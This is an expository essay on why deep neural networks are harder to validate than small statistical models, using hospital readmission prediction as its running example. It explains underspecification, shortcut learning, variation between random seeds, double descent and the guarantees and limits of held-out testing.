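# Why deep models fail in more ways than shallow ones, and what can be checked before deployment

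## What a small statistical model lets its users check

A predictive model is a formula that turns measurements of a case into a forecast about it. Hospitals use such models to predict which patients will return soon after discharge, and banks use them to predict which borrowers will default. For most of the twentieth century, these formulas were short enough that an analyst could print every number on one page and examine each one. A deep neural network does the same kind of work with millions or billions of numbers, too many for anyone to examine individually. Anyone who deploys a model needs a reason to expect it to work on new cases, and several of the reasons statisticians traditionally gave depend on the model being small.

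### Two models for one task

The running example is a hospital's attempt to predict, when a patient leaves, whether that patient will be back within 30 days. The small model is a logistic regression with nine predictors, such as age, length of stay and number of earlier admissions. It multiplies each predictor x by a coefficient b, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability p:

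p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₉x₉)))

The ten numbers b₀ to b₉ are the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Hospitals already use formulas of about this size. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) lists the LACE index, which has four inputs, and the HOSPITAL score, which has seven.

The large model is a neural network that passes 2,000 entries from the patient's electronic record through nine layers of 1,000 units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The weights are parameters too, with two million between the record and the first layer and one million between each layer and the next, or about ten million in total. The final step is again a logistic regression, but its predictors are the 1,000 outputs of the ninth layer,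 which no person chose.

Training means searching for parameter values that make a loss small, where the loss measures how badly the predictions fit the known outcomes. Both models can use the same loss, the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. For a patient who returned, −log(q) is about 0.1 if the forecast was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1.

The goal is a model that predicts well for new patients. Its training error is its average error on the cases used to train it, while its true error is the average error it would make over the whole population from which those cases come. A model overfits when it matches accidents of its training cases, so that its training error falls well below its true error. To detect overfitting, analysts keep back a held-out set of cases used only to estimate the true error. This estimate assumes that the training and held-out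 cases are independent draws from one population, meaning that they all come from the same source and none carries information about another. Hospital data can violate this assumption because one patient may account for several admissions.

A small model fitted to many cases has little room to overfit. In *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data*, Shao, Shu and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression to 62,085 admissions at a Shanghai hospital. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen readmitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted, was 0.743 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). To estimate how much of that score came from chance patterns in the data, they refitted the model to 1,000 samples redrawn at random from the same admissions. The corrected AUC was also 0.743. The network in the running example would have about 160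 parameters per admission, and therefore far more room to fit chance patterns.

Larger models do not always predict readmission better than small ones, and where a deep network does, its advantage is modest. The 2026 readmission paper that lists the LACE index gives that index an AUC of about 0.68 and cites 0.75 to 0.76 for deep learning on the records of 216,221 patients, though the two figures come from different patients. *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* reports that, in an Australian hospital, logistic regression did better than two methods built from many decision trees. *Predicting 30-day hospital readmissions using ClinicalT5* cites a review of nine studies in which deep models did best and a separate comparison in which they brought no significant improvement.

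Testing on held-out cases also reveals little about how a model will perform under distribution shift, when the cases met in deployment differ from the population the data came from. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, predicted prostate cancer from the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, using a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees. When he split the men at random into halves, the forest misclassified 1 of the 51 held-out men. When he trained on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested on the rest, it misclassified 12. He suspected that the laboratory's methods had drifted slightly during the study. Shift affects small models too, though in his other example, a logistic regression for sick newborns, the error rose only from 20% to 22% in the following year.

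### Reading the small model

The user of the ten-parameter model can check how precisely each coefficient is estimated, as well as count the model's mistakes. Standard software prints each coefficient with a standard error, an estimate of how much the coefficient would vary if the model were refitted to new samples of the same size. The coefficient plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Over repeated samples, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

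The Shanghai regression by Shao and colleagues included length of stay and diagnosis group among its predictors of readmission. Each extra day in hospital multiplied the odds of readmission by 1.016, with an interval from 1.009 to 1.023, so ten extra days raise the odds by about 17%. For one diagnosis group in which readmission was rare, the interval ran from 0.001 to 0.069. Readers can see from this nearly seventyfold range that the estimate is very imprecise. The intervals assume that admissions are independent and that the formula is correct.

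A doctor can also check whether a coefficient's sign makes sense, though this takes some care. In the Shanghai data, readmitted patients had shorter stays, a median of 3 days against 4, yet the coefficient for length of stay was positive. This is because the coefficient compares patients within the same diagnosis group, where, as Shao and colleagues suggest, a long stay probably marks a complicated illness. Anyone who reads the coefficient table can also spot possible problems in the data. *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models* reports a regression in which the odds of readmission were about 12 times higher for discharges in 2023 than for those in 2021, and 13 times higher in 2024. A jump of that size looks more like a change in record-keeping than a change in patients.

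The best-known case of a suspicious sign concerns pneumonia. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist, worked on a project that trained several models to predict which patients would die of it. He recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that a neural network was more accurate than a set of readable rules. But one rule predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. The doctors thought the pattern was real. They regarded asthmatics as high-risk patients and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that lowered asthmatics' risk. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, reasoned that the network had probably absorbed the same pattern. He worried more about similar patterns that the rules had missed,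 because the asthma pattern could be corrected.

The network has no single coefficient for asthma or length of stay that a user could read from a table. A longer stay may raise the network's output for one patient and lower it for another, depending on the other 1,999 entries in the record. A user can still change one input and see how the prediction changes, but each test covers only one patient, whereas a coefficient covers all of them.

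The loss of a logistic regression, seen as a surface over the possible parameter values, is shaped like a bowl and normally has a single lowest point, so two analysts with the same data and the same predictors get the same ten coefficients. But if one predictor is an exact combination of others, many settings fit equally well, and if some combination of predictors perfectly separates the readmitted patients from the rest, the best coefficients grow without limit. The statistician David Cox warned that perfect separation becomes quite likely when there are many predictors.

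A network's loss surface has many low points. Some differ only trivially, since swapping two units in a layer, together with their weights, changes the parameters without changing any prediction. More importantly, others represent different models of the data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, trained a small network 100 times on data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal held-out error, each giving a different picture of the data. Researchers now use the term underspecification for the general condition in which different models fit about equally well. It also removes the usual basis for standard errors, since an interval around a weight means little when another run would put a different quantity in that weight's place.

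Analysts of small models also plot residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions. If the model underestimates the risk for every patient over 85, a plot of residuals against age will show it. Analysts can draw the same plot for a network, but the check was never as strong as the textbooks implied. Breiman reports that William Cleveland, one of the method's founders, conceded that it could not uncover a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions. A model with nine predictors already exceeds that limit. With 2,000 inputs, plotting residuals against each one would still leave nearly all combinations of inputs unexamined.

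Finally, the user can remove one patient's data, refit the model and see which coefficients change. With ten parameters this takes a fraction of a second, and linear regression has a formula that gives the answer without refitting. A neural network may need hours for each run. Two runs on identical data can also differ because of their starting weights, so a change after removing a patient may not be due to the removal.

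### Four meanings of "deep"

A "deep" model is literally one with many layers. In practice, it also has a very large number of parameters, features learned during training, and a training problem with many solutions. Each of these three properties interferes with a different check, and each can occur without the others.

If the units only added up weighted inputs, the nine layers would reduce to a single linear formula. With the nonlinear step, a weight in the fourth layer affects the output through all the layers above it, so it has no fixed effect that a user could look up.

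Even a plain regression can have so many parameters that its coefficients can't be interpreted, and yet predict well. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described a logistic regression with 162 coefficients, only one of them statistically significant. He called the confidence intervals useless. The model still predicted slightly better than a neural network with 2,000 weights, and it kept its advantage over a smaller scorecard on samples taken one, two and three years later.

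Learned features most clearly distinguish the network from a regression. An analyst who puts "number of earlier admissions" into a model knows what it measures and which sign to expect for its coefficient, but a unit in a network's ninth layer measures whatever combination of inputs from the record helped to reduce the loss. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that networks would need important properties built in by hand to solve hard perception problems. Barak, in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, judges that they were completely wrong, and that learned internal representations make deep learning a different process from fitting a curve. The learned features that make the network successful also make it hard to interpret.

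A model can have many solutions without many parameters, as the small network with 32 solutions shows, and it can have many parameters without being deep. Kernel methods, such as the support vector machine, work as if they had added thousands of products of the original inputs to a linear model. By Breiman's count, 30 inputs become about 40,000 features when products of up to four inputs are included. These features are fixed in advance, and the training problem is still bowl-shaped. A random forest has no layers of weights, but it chooses its cut-off points from the data, and a different random draw produces different trees.

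| Model | Many layers | Many adjustable quantities | Learned features | Many solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ten parameters | no | no | no | normally no |
| Kernel method | no | yes | no | normally no |
| Random forest | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Small neural network | no | no | yes | yes |
| Network with ten million parameters | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Breiman, Efron and the value of a readable model

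Well before deep learning became common, statisticians argued over how much the loss of readability matters. In 2001, Leo Breiman claimed that his profession was too attached to readable models. He wrote that a coefficient table describes the model's mechanism rather than nature's, so the conclusions may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. The usual checks might not reveal the problem. In a simulated regression with seven predictors, he found that standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved. He proposed judging a model first by its accuracy on held-out cases and looking for an explanation afterwards.

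Efron replied in the same issue that the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle", sometimes with more knobs than data points. He added that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones, which makes them look better than they are. Nineteen years later, Efron wrote that Breiman had "turned out to be more prescient than me", since prediction algorithms had taken over the field much as Breiman had suggested. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, whose work spans both traditions, answered in *Discussion of “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution” by Bradley Efron* (2020) that they saw "more of a continuum" between the old methods and the new.

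Efron did not accept that accuracy is enough. In the prostate study, he removed all 348 genes that the random forest had used and retrained it on the rest, and it made no errors on the 51 held-out men. The forest could evidently reach the same accuracy from different genes, so its list of important ones was a poor guide to the disease. By contrast, when Efron fitted the same logistic regression to a second year of data on sick newborns, all six coefficients that had been statistically significant kept their signs, including those for gestational age and birth weight, although several changed considerably in size. Breiman was right that a readable model can be wrong, but its errors are easier to find because doctors can check each coefficient against what they know or against a second year of data.

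## Why a large network has more ways to fail

The equation w₁ + w₂ = 1 has infinitely many solutions, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, and both inputs and the outcome equal 1 in every training case. All three solutions fit the training data perfectly, but for a new case with inputs 1 and 0, they predict 1, 0 and 3. The readmission network has far more parameters than admissions, so it also has many solutions that fit the training data but can disagree on new cases. Training returns one of them.

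D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start from the same analogy. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with nearly equal held-out error. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other cases, because held-out error gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### Two features that agree until deployment

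A hypothetical hospital records whether each patient's kidney test was abnormal and whether staff ordered an extra blood test at night. Staff order the night test exactly when the kidney test is abnormal, so the two facts always agree. Either one correctly predicts whether a patient will later have a complication 90% of the time. Model A uses only the kidney result, and model B uses only the night order. On 1,000 held-out patients, they make the same 100 mistakes. Adding more patients from this hospital would never show a difference between the models.

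In a second hospital, staff test abnormal patients in the morning and run routine tests on everyone else at night. The kidney result is still right for 90% of patients, so model A is still wrong for 10%. Model B now gives the opposite answer for every patient and is wrong for 90%.

The result barely changes if the two facts disagree for 1% of patients in the first hospital. The models could then give different predictions for only ten of the 1,000 held-out patients, so their error rates could differ by at most one percentage point.

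Someone fitting a logistic regression with both inputs would notice the duplication, because standard software drops one input or reports a very large standard error. Training a network on 2,000 entries produces no such warning.

### Same data, same code, different seeds

To find out how often this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network several times on the same data. In most experiments they changed only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. After confirming that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, they ran stress tests, which use cases chosen to probe one required behaviour. They asked whether stress-test scores varied more than held-out scores, whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores, and whether the differences were too systematic to be chance.

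D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the held-out photographs did not detectably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The researchers repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger image collection. These copies averaged 55.5% on pixelated photographs, far higher than ResNet-50. But their accuracy on low-contrast photographs still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

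Another case study, similar to the hospital example above, used a network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three types of network unit. Their scores on held-out data all fell between 34.59 and 36.61, where higher is better.

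The stress test concerned the timing of blood tests. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours in these records, but staff ordered routine tests in the morning and extra ones for patients who worried them. The time of a test therefore reflects the staff's concern as well as the patient's condition, and another hospital may keep a different schedule. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. These changes also reversed many more decisions in one network than in another that differed only in seed, and the reversed decisions were mostly for different patients or at different times.

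### Shortcuts, and why the cause matters

In shortcut learning, a model predicts from something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. For example, doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network for diagnosing such lesions relied strongly on these marks (cited in D'Amour et al.). The ink does predict cancer in the training images, since the doctor who drew it may have known things that the image does not show. But in deployment, the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis before any doctor has marked the lesion, so the ink will be missing.

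D'Amour and colleagues classify this as a structural failure. The model with the lowest held-out error has to use the ink, so a developer who retrains the network with another seed should get the same defect. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data causes the same kind of failure. In an underspecified failure, a model trained on the same data could do just as well on held-out cases without the shortcut, and whether training produces such a model depends partly on the seed.

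A task with coloured digits shows how one kind of failure turns into the other. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, trained models to classify digits whose colour matched the label in most training images but indicated the wrong label at test time. He varied the share of incorrect training labels. When fewer than 10% were incorrect, shape predicted the label better than colour did, and standard training worked well. Above 20%, colour predicted the label better, so a model that ignored colour could no longer have the lowest held-out error.

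Shortcuts that depend on the seed appear in language models too. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, from scratch five times. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times, giving it a shorter second round of training to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well, and their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. The researchers then tested whether each model scored "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others.

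The two kinds of failure need different remedies. To remove a structural shortcut, developers need other data, for instance from several hospitals, and must usually accept a worse score on held-out cases from the original source. Removing an underspecified shortcut may not lower that score. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without the time stamps, and its held-out performance did not change.

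### Solutions that new seeds do not reach

A developer can't reliably tell the two kinds apart by retraining a few times, because every copy can take the shortcut even when the data don't require it. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) show this with an experiment in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They built images from four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house-number digit, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Each tile showed one of two classes, and in training all four tiles agreed with the label, so a network could learn the task from any of them. Each of four test sets kept one tile informative and randomised the rest.

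Networks trained in the standard way relied only on the handwritten digit, the easiest tile. They reached 99.8% accuracy when the digit was informative, but 50.0%, the same as guessing, when the only informative tile was the house number or the vehicle. Changing the starting weights made no difference, although the data allowed at least three other solutions. The preference for the easiest tile came from the training method.

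To reach the other solutions, Teney and colleagues trained several networks together and added a penalty to the loss. For each image, they computed each network's input gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients, which is zero when the networks respond to unrelated changes. A second penalty discouraged the networks from responding to changes that never occur in natural images, such as a change in one isolated pixel. With eight networks and a final round of fine-tuning, the best network on each test set scored as follows.

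| Informative tile | Standard training | Best of eight networks | Network trained on that test condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

The researchers picked the best network by its test results. The experiment therefore shows that these solutions exist, but a user without labelled test cases would not know which one to choose.

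The same team found a similar spread in real medical images. The task was to recognise tumours in tissue images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The team froze a trained network's learned features and retrained only the last step, which is a linear formula. Standard training scored 68.4% on the new hospitals. The best of 12 models trained with the penalties scored 81.6%, but accuracy on images from the training hospitals did not predict which model that would be. So the linear formula can be underspecified even when the features are fixed.

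### Repeated training of recent language models

Researchers have repeated these tests on newer systems, mostly by fine-tuning the same model several times. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used 460 hours of English recordings to fine-tune a language model that transcribes speech, and did this six times. Every run began from identical weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the recordings and which units were randomly switched off during training. Across the runs, the share of wrongly transcribed words varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same source and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The run with the best held-out score had the worst score on Common Voice.

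The seed also affected how well the system served different groups. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group, and that rate varied by 4.68 points across seeds. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. More and better training data can remove much of the variation between seeds. After Ginjala and colleagues added 500 hours of more varied speech, the seed caused more variation than a deliberate change in audio compression on 6 of 30 fairness comparisons, down from 23.

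Seeds affect only some behaviours. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion parameters. Changing the seed changed the model's accuracy more than any tested change to the data or training recipe. But all three versions reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, probably because the training examples demonstrated both directly. Safety can be among the less stable properties. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, though some of that range came from randomness in generating the answers.

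Other results suggest that training from scratch is more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes, and reports highly consistent training with a few outlier runs. The largest model had 410 million parameters, so the result may not apply to current systems. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of copies of a model trained with different random seeds. The copies first became more alike, then diverged, and only the larger models later converged again. Copies agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, as one would expect if they differ most where the training data provide the least information.

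### How much of the variation is test-set noise

Two copies can score differently on a finite test set even if their true errors are equal, which is a serious objection to many reports of seed effects. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reported an experiment with 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, in which accuracies near 90.5% were about as common as accuracies near 91.0%. Jordan (2023) showed in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that standard networks trained on such data differ little in true error. He found that a network's mistakes on different pictures are roughly independent, as if each training run tossed a separate weighted coin for every picture. For 10,000 test pictures and an error rate of 9%, this gives a standard deviation of at most √(0.09 × 0.91 / 10,000), or 0.29 percentage points. Two runs that score half a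 point apart may therefore be equally good.

Jordan's result is compatible with underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues had checked whether chance alone could explain the variation among their 50 image classifiers. It could on ordinary ImageNet photographs (p = 0.20), but it was a poor explanation on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings (p = 0.002). Ginjala and colleagues tested the chance explanation directly by enlarging their set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998. The interval due to the choice of recordings became nine times narrower, while the variation between seeds hardly changed.

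Some of the smaller results in the 2020 paper are less certain. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy within four skin types. The variation was larger than chance would easily explain for only one type (p = 0.03). In four independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time. They call this analysis exploratory.

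Models with the same true error can also make different predictions. The 50 ImageNet classifiers had nearly the same accuracy, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 16% of the ordinary held-out photographs. Marx and colleagues, among others, call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. Teney and colleagues distinguish it from underspecification because it concerns cases from the training population, where held-out accuracy is a valid measure. In a hospital, the random seed could therefore determine which patients get a high-risk forecast, even if the overall error rate stays the same.

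### Why more parameters can reduce error

For many models, test error falls as parameters are added, rises as the model starts to fit noise, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training case exactly. Many textbooks teach that a model with too many parameters overfits, but because of the second fall, a network large enough to fit even random labels can still predict well.

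Extra parameters can reduce the effect of a measurement error on later predictions. Suppose one training outcome contains an error of 1, and a model whose k features each equal +1 or −1 fits that outcome exactly, including the error. With one feature, every later prediction is off by 1. With k features, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights fits the error by giving each feature a weight of +1/k or −1/k. In a new case with random signs, these contributions mostly cancel, and their average squared effect is k × (1/k)², or 1/k, which is 0.01 for 100 features.

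This depends on training finding the solution with small weights. In a linear model, the usual step-by-step method finds it if all weights start at zero. But preferring small weights can also do harm. If only one of the 100 features mattered, the small-weight solution would spread that feature's effect over all of them and make it too weak. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second fall to well-chosen inductive biases, meaning preferences for some solutions over others that fit equally well.

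Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses simple linear models to reproduce double descent and benign overfitting, in which a model fits noise in its training data and still predicts well. In his view, neither requires a new theory of generalisation. He argues that flexible models work if they have soft biases toward suitable solutions, without limiting the number of solutions in advance. He grants that deep learning differs from other methods in other ways.

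Wilson's argument shows that a network with very many parameters can still predict well, but such a network may fail when deployed on different data. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network with random, fixed weights in its first layer and trained weights in its second. When the network was very large, two versions with different random weights had practically the same error on the training population, yet their predictions differed almost as much as is possible for two models with that error. A small change in the inputs, chosen to harm one version, roughly tripled that version's error and left the other's nearly unchanged. Real data will rarely shift in the worst possible direction, so the result shows only that such failures can happen. It also shows that extra parameters can lower held-out error while leaving much of the model's behaviour undetermined.

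### What small models share, and what depth adds

A model with two parameters can have the same problem. The standard epidemic model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its parameters are the transmission rate β and the average infectious period of D days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2. In the model, about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues simulated this model and found forecasts that differed even more.

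They also examined a linear model that predicts pressure in the eye from genetic variants. People tend to inherit certain variants together, which makes many of them nearly interchangeable, so analysts pick one variant from each group inherited together. They made 1,000 versions of the model with different picks. All did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied far more among non-British participants. The correlation between the versions' ranks in the two populations was only 0.135.

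Small models can also fail in this way, so depth cannot be the whole cause. The four properties that people mean by "deep" contribute to these failures in different ways.

| Property | What it adds | In a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Many parameters | More weight settings that fit the same cases | Possible when inputs nearly duplicate each other, as in the genetic model |
| Learned features | Shortcuts that no analyst chose, such as ink | Analysts choose the inputs, though one may still mislead, as asthma did |
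| Many solutions | Behaviour that depends on the seed | Possible, as in the epidemic model |
| Many layers | Causes that are hard to trace through the weights | No hidden layers to trace |

Structural failures come mainly from the data, and they can be as severe in a ten-parameter regression as in a network. The small model's main advantage is that its user can often identify what information is missing. An epidemiologist can see from the formula that case counts don't determine D, the time patients stay infectious, and can measure it separately. Nobody can list the missing information this way for a network with ten million weights.

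### Can statistics alone establish reliability?

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that statistics alone cannot make a network trustworthy. Every estimate of error rests on assumptions. A test-set error rate, for instance, predicts future error only if future cases resemble the test cases. Data cannot confirm all such assumptions, because infinitely many models fit any set of observations and disagree about the next one. Scorzato concludes that people must also judge the assumptions, and can do so only if the assumptions are few and simple.

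He thinks logistic regression does well here because a list of its features is enough, as the data then determine the coefficients. For a network, he would also list the starting weights, since nobody has found simple rules that make the outcome independent of them. That makes the list too long for anyone to examine. He concedes that traditional science faces the same basic difficulty, since Newton's laws passed tests for over two centuries before physicists discovered their limits.

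The first part of the argument is sound, as the two-hospital example shows. No number of held-out patients from the first hospital could have revealed the problem with model B. But this part applies equally to a regression. The claim about starting weights is only partly right. Scorzato accepts a model if its results follow a stable statistical distribution whatever the details. Jordan's networks come close to that standard for accuracy on the training population, but their starting weights matter much more under distribution shift.

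Simple models can also fail. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the epidemic model was correct by construction and short enough to write on one line, but without another measurement its forecasts could still be badly wrong.

Sometimes a network can also be checked by measuring its accuracy on a small labelled sample from the place of deployment. In the tumour study, Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images from the new hospitals, fewer than 1,000, and measured each model's accuracy on them. The correlation between this accuracy and accuracy on the full test data was 0.9987. A hospital could therefore use such a sample to choose the better model without understanding its weights, but it would need a new sample whenever its scanners, patients or procedures changed.

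## Held-out testing and what it guarantees

A small labelled sample was enough to choose among the tumour networks because a tester can count a model's mistakes without understanding the model. The count is informative as long as the cases were not used in training. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that limits how far the error rate on such a sample is likely to fall below the true error rate, for any kind of model.

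### Split, train, freeze, test

Suppose a hospital has records of 60,000 discharges. Its analysts pick 10,000 at random as the held-out set. They train several candidate models on most of the other records and use the rest, the validation set, to choose among the candidates and settle details such as the number of layers. Then they freeze everything that affects the chosen model's predictions: the weights, the rule for filling in missing entries, and the cut-off above which the hospital will treat a patient as high-risk. They run the model on the 10,000 held-out records only after freezing it, and only once, and count its mistakes.

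Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) describes held-out testing as a game between a learner and a verifier. The learner must commit to a model without knowing the test cases. The verifier then draws the cases, counts the errors and calculates a limit on the true error. The learner may use any training method, and the verifier does not need to know which.

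### Hoeffding's inequality for one model

For one fixed model and n independent held-out cases, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is the probability of a wrong conclusion that the tester is willing to accept. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing by 2n, or 20,000, and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. If the hospital's model makes 800 mistakes, its test error is 8%, and the hospital can state with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 9.2%. As with a coefficient's confidence interval, the 95% refers to repeated samples: if the test were repeated on many new samples, the bounds calculated this way would hold at least 95% of the time.

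Halving the margin takes four times as many test cases. The margin is 12.2 points for 100 cases and 3.9 points for 1,000. Getting it down to one point takes about 15,000 cases, according to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

To prove this, let p be the true error, and let X be 1 if the model gets a case wrong and 0 if it gets the case right, so that the mean of X is p. The test error falls short of p by at least t when the sum of (p − X) over all n cases is at least nt. For any positive number λ, this happens exactly when exp(λ × sum) is at least exp(λnt). Since exp(λ × sum) is never negative, Markov's inequality applies, and the probability that it reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. The probability of a shortfall of t or more is therefore at most the mean of exp(λ × sum) divided by exp(λnt).

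Because the cases are independent, this mean is a product of n equal factors, one per case. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) when the quantity stays within a range of length 1. The probability is then at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλt). This bound is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin in the inequality.

The result is cautious because it allows for a true error near 50%, where test results vary most. Langford recommends calculating the limit exactly from the binomial distribution, which would lower it for the hospital from 9.2% to about 8.5%.

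The proof also requires the score to be an average over cases of a quantity with a known range. The error rate qualifies because each case counts as 0 or 1, but the average of the loss −log(q) does not. That loss grows without limit as q approaches zero, so one confident mistake can dominate the average. The AUC, the usual score for readmission models, compares pairs of patients, so it needs a different formula.

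### Why the number of parameters does not appear

The proof doesn't depend on the model's internals. Once the analysts have frozen the model, it is a single function that is right or wrong on each case, and the proof uses only how often it is wrong. If a regression with ten parameters and a network with ten billion each make 800 mistakes on the same 10,000 patients, both get the same 9.2% limit on their error rate.

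The large network may still overfit, and its test error will then be high. The inequality limits only how misleading the test error can be, not how high. The number of parameters matters when developers judge a model by its training error, because the model was fitted to the same cases used to test it.

The guarantee also covers only an average over patients in which every mistake counts the same. If 8% of patients return within 30 days, a useless model that predicts that nobody will return also has an error of 8% and gets the same limit. Models A and B, which used the kidney test and the night order, would also get identical limits. The hospital can supplement the held-out test of a ten-parameter model by reading the coefficients, but with a large network it depends much more on the test, and so on whether the test meets its conditions.

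### A fixed model and independent cases

The inequality covers only a model that the developers chose without looking at the test results. If they try 20 models on the held-out set and keep the best, its score is probably partly luck. The inequality also doesn't cover a model that changes after the test. A hospital that retrains its model every quarter, or lowers the cut-off after complaints from doctors, is using a model that nobody has tested. So is a company that buys access to a language model if the supplier later updates it.

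Some language models generate their answers partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The guarantee still holds if the model draws fresh random numbers for each question. Its true error is then the chance of a mistake over both the questions and the random numbers.

Independence of the examples is harder to secure. Langford writes that his results rest on only one unverifiable assumption, which is that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution of interest. In his example of a model that forecasts rain, this assumption is not exactly true because weather on consecutive days is related, but he considers it a reasonable approximation for days that are far apart.

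Repeat patients are the usual problem in hospital data. Suppose the 10,000 held-out discharges come from 2,000 patients with five each, and the model gets each patient's five either all right or all wrong. The test then contains only 2,000 independent results, and the margin is 2.7 points instead of 1.2. Similarly, a language model test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong.

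When some of a patient's discharges are in the training data and others are in the held-out set, a network with millions of parameters may learn to recognise the patient from an unusual combination of entries and predict the same outcome as last time. Its test error will then be lower than its error on new patients. Analysts can prevent this by keeping all of a patient's discharges in the same set.

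### Wrong answers in the test set

A test measures how often the model disagrees with the recorded answers, which are sometimes wrong. For example, a hospital's records may miss a patient's return to a different hospital. For a yes-or-no question, suppose the model's real error rate is p, a share r of the recorded answers is wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. The measured error rate is then p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, because a wrong record makes a correct prediction count as a mistake and a wrong prediction count as correct.

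If 5% of the answers in a test set are wrong, a model with a real error of 30% has a measured error of 32%, but a model with a real error of 2% has a measured error of 6.8%, more than three times the true figure. Wrong answers therefore distort the results most for the best models, and adding more cases of the same quality does not help.

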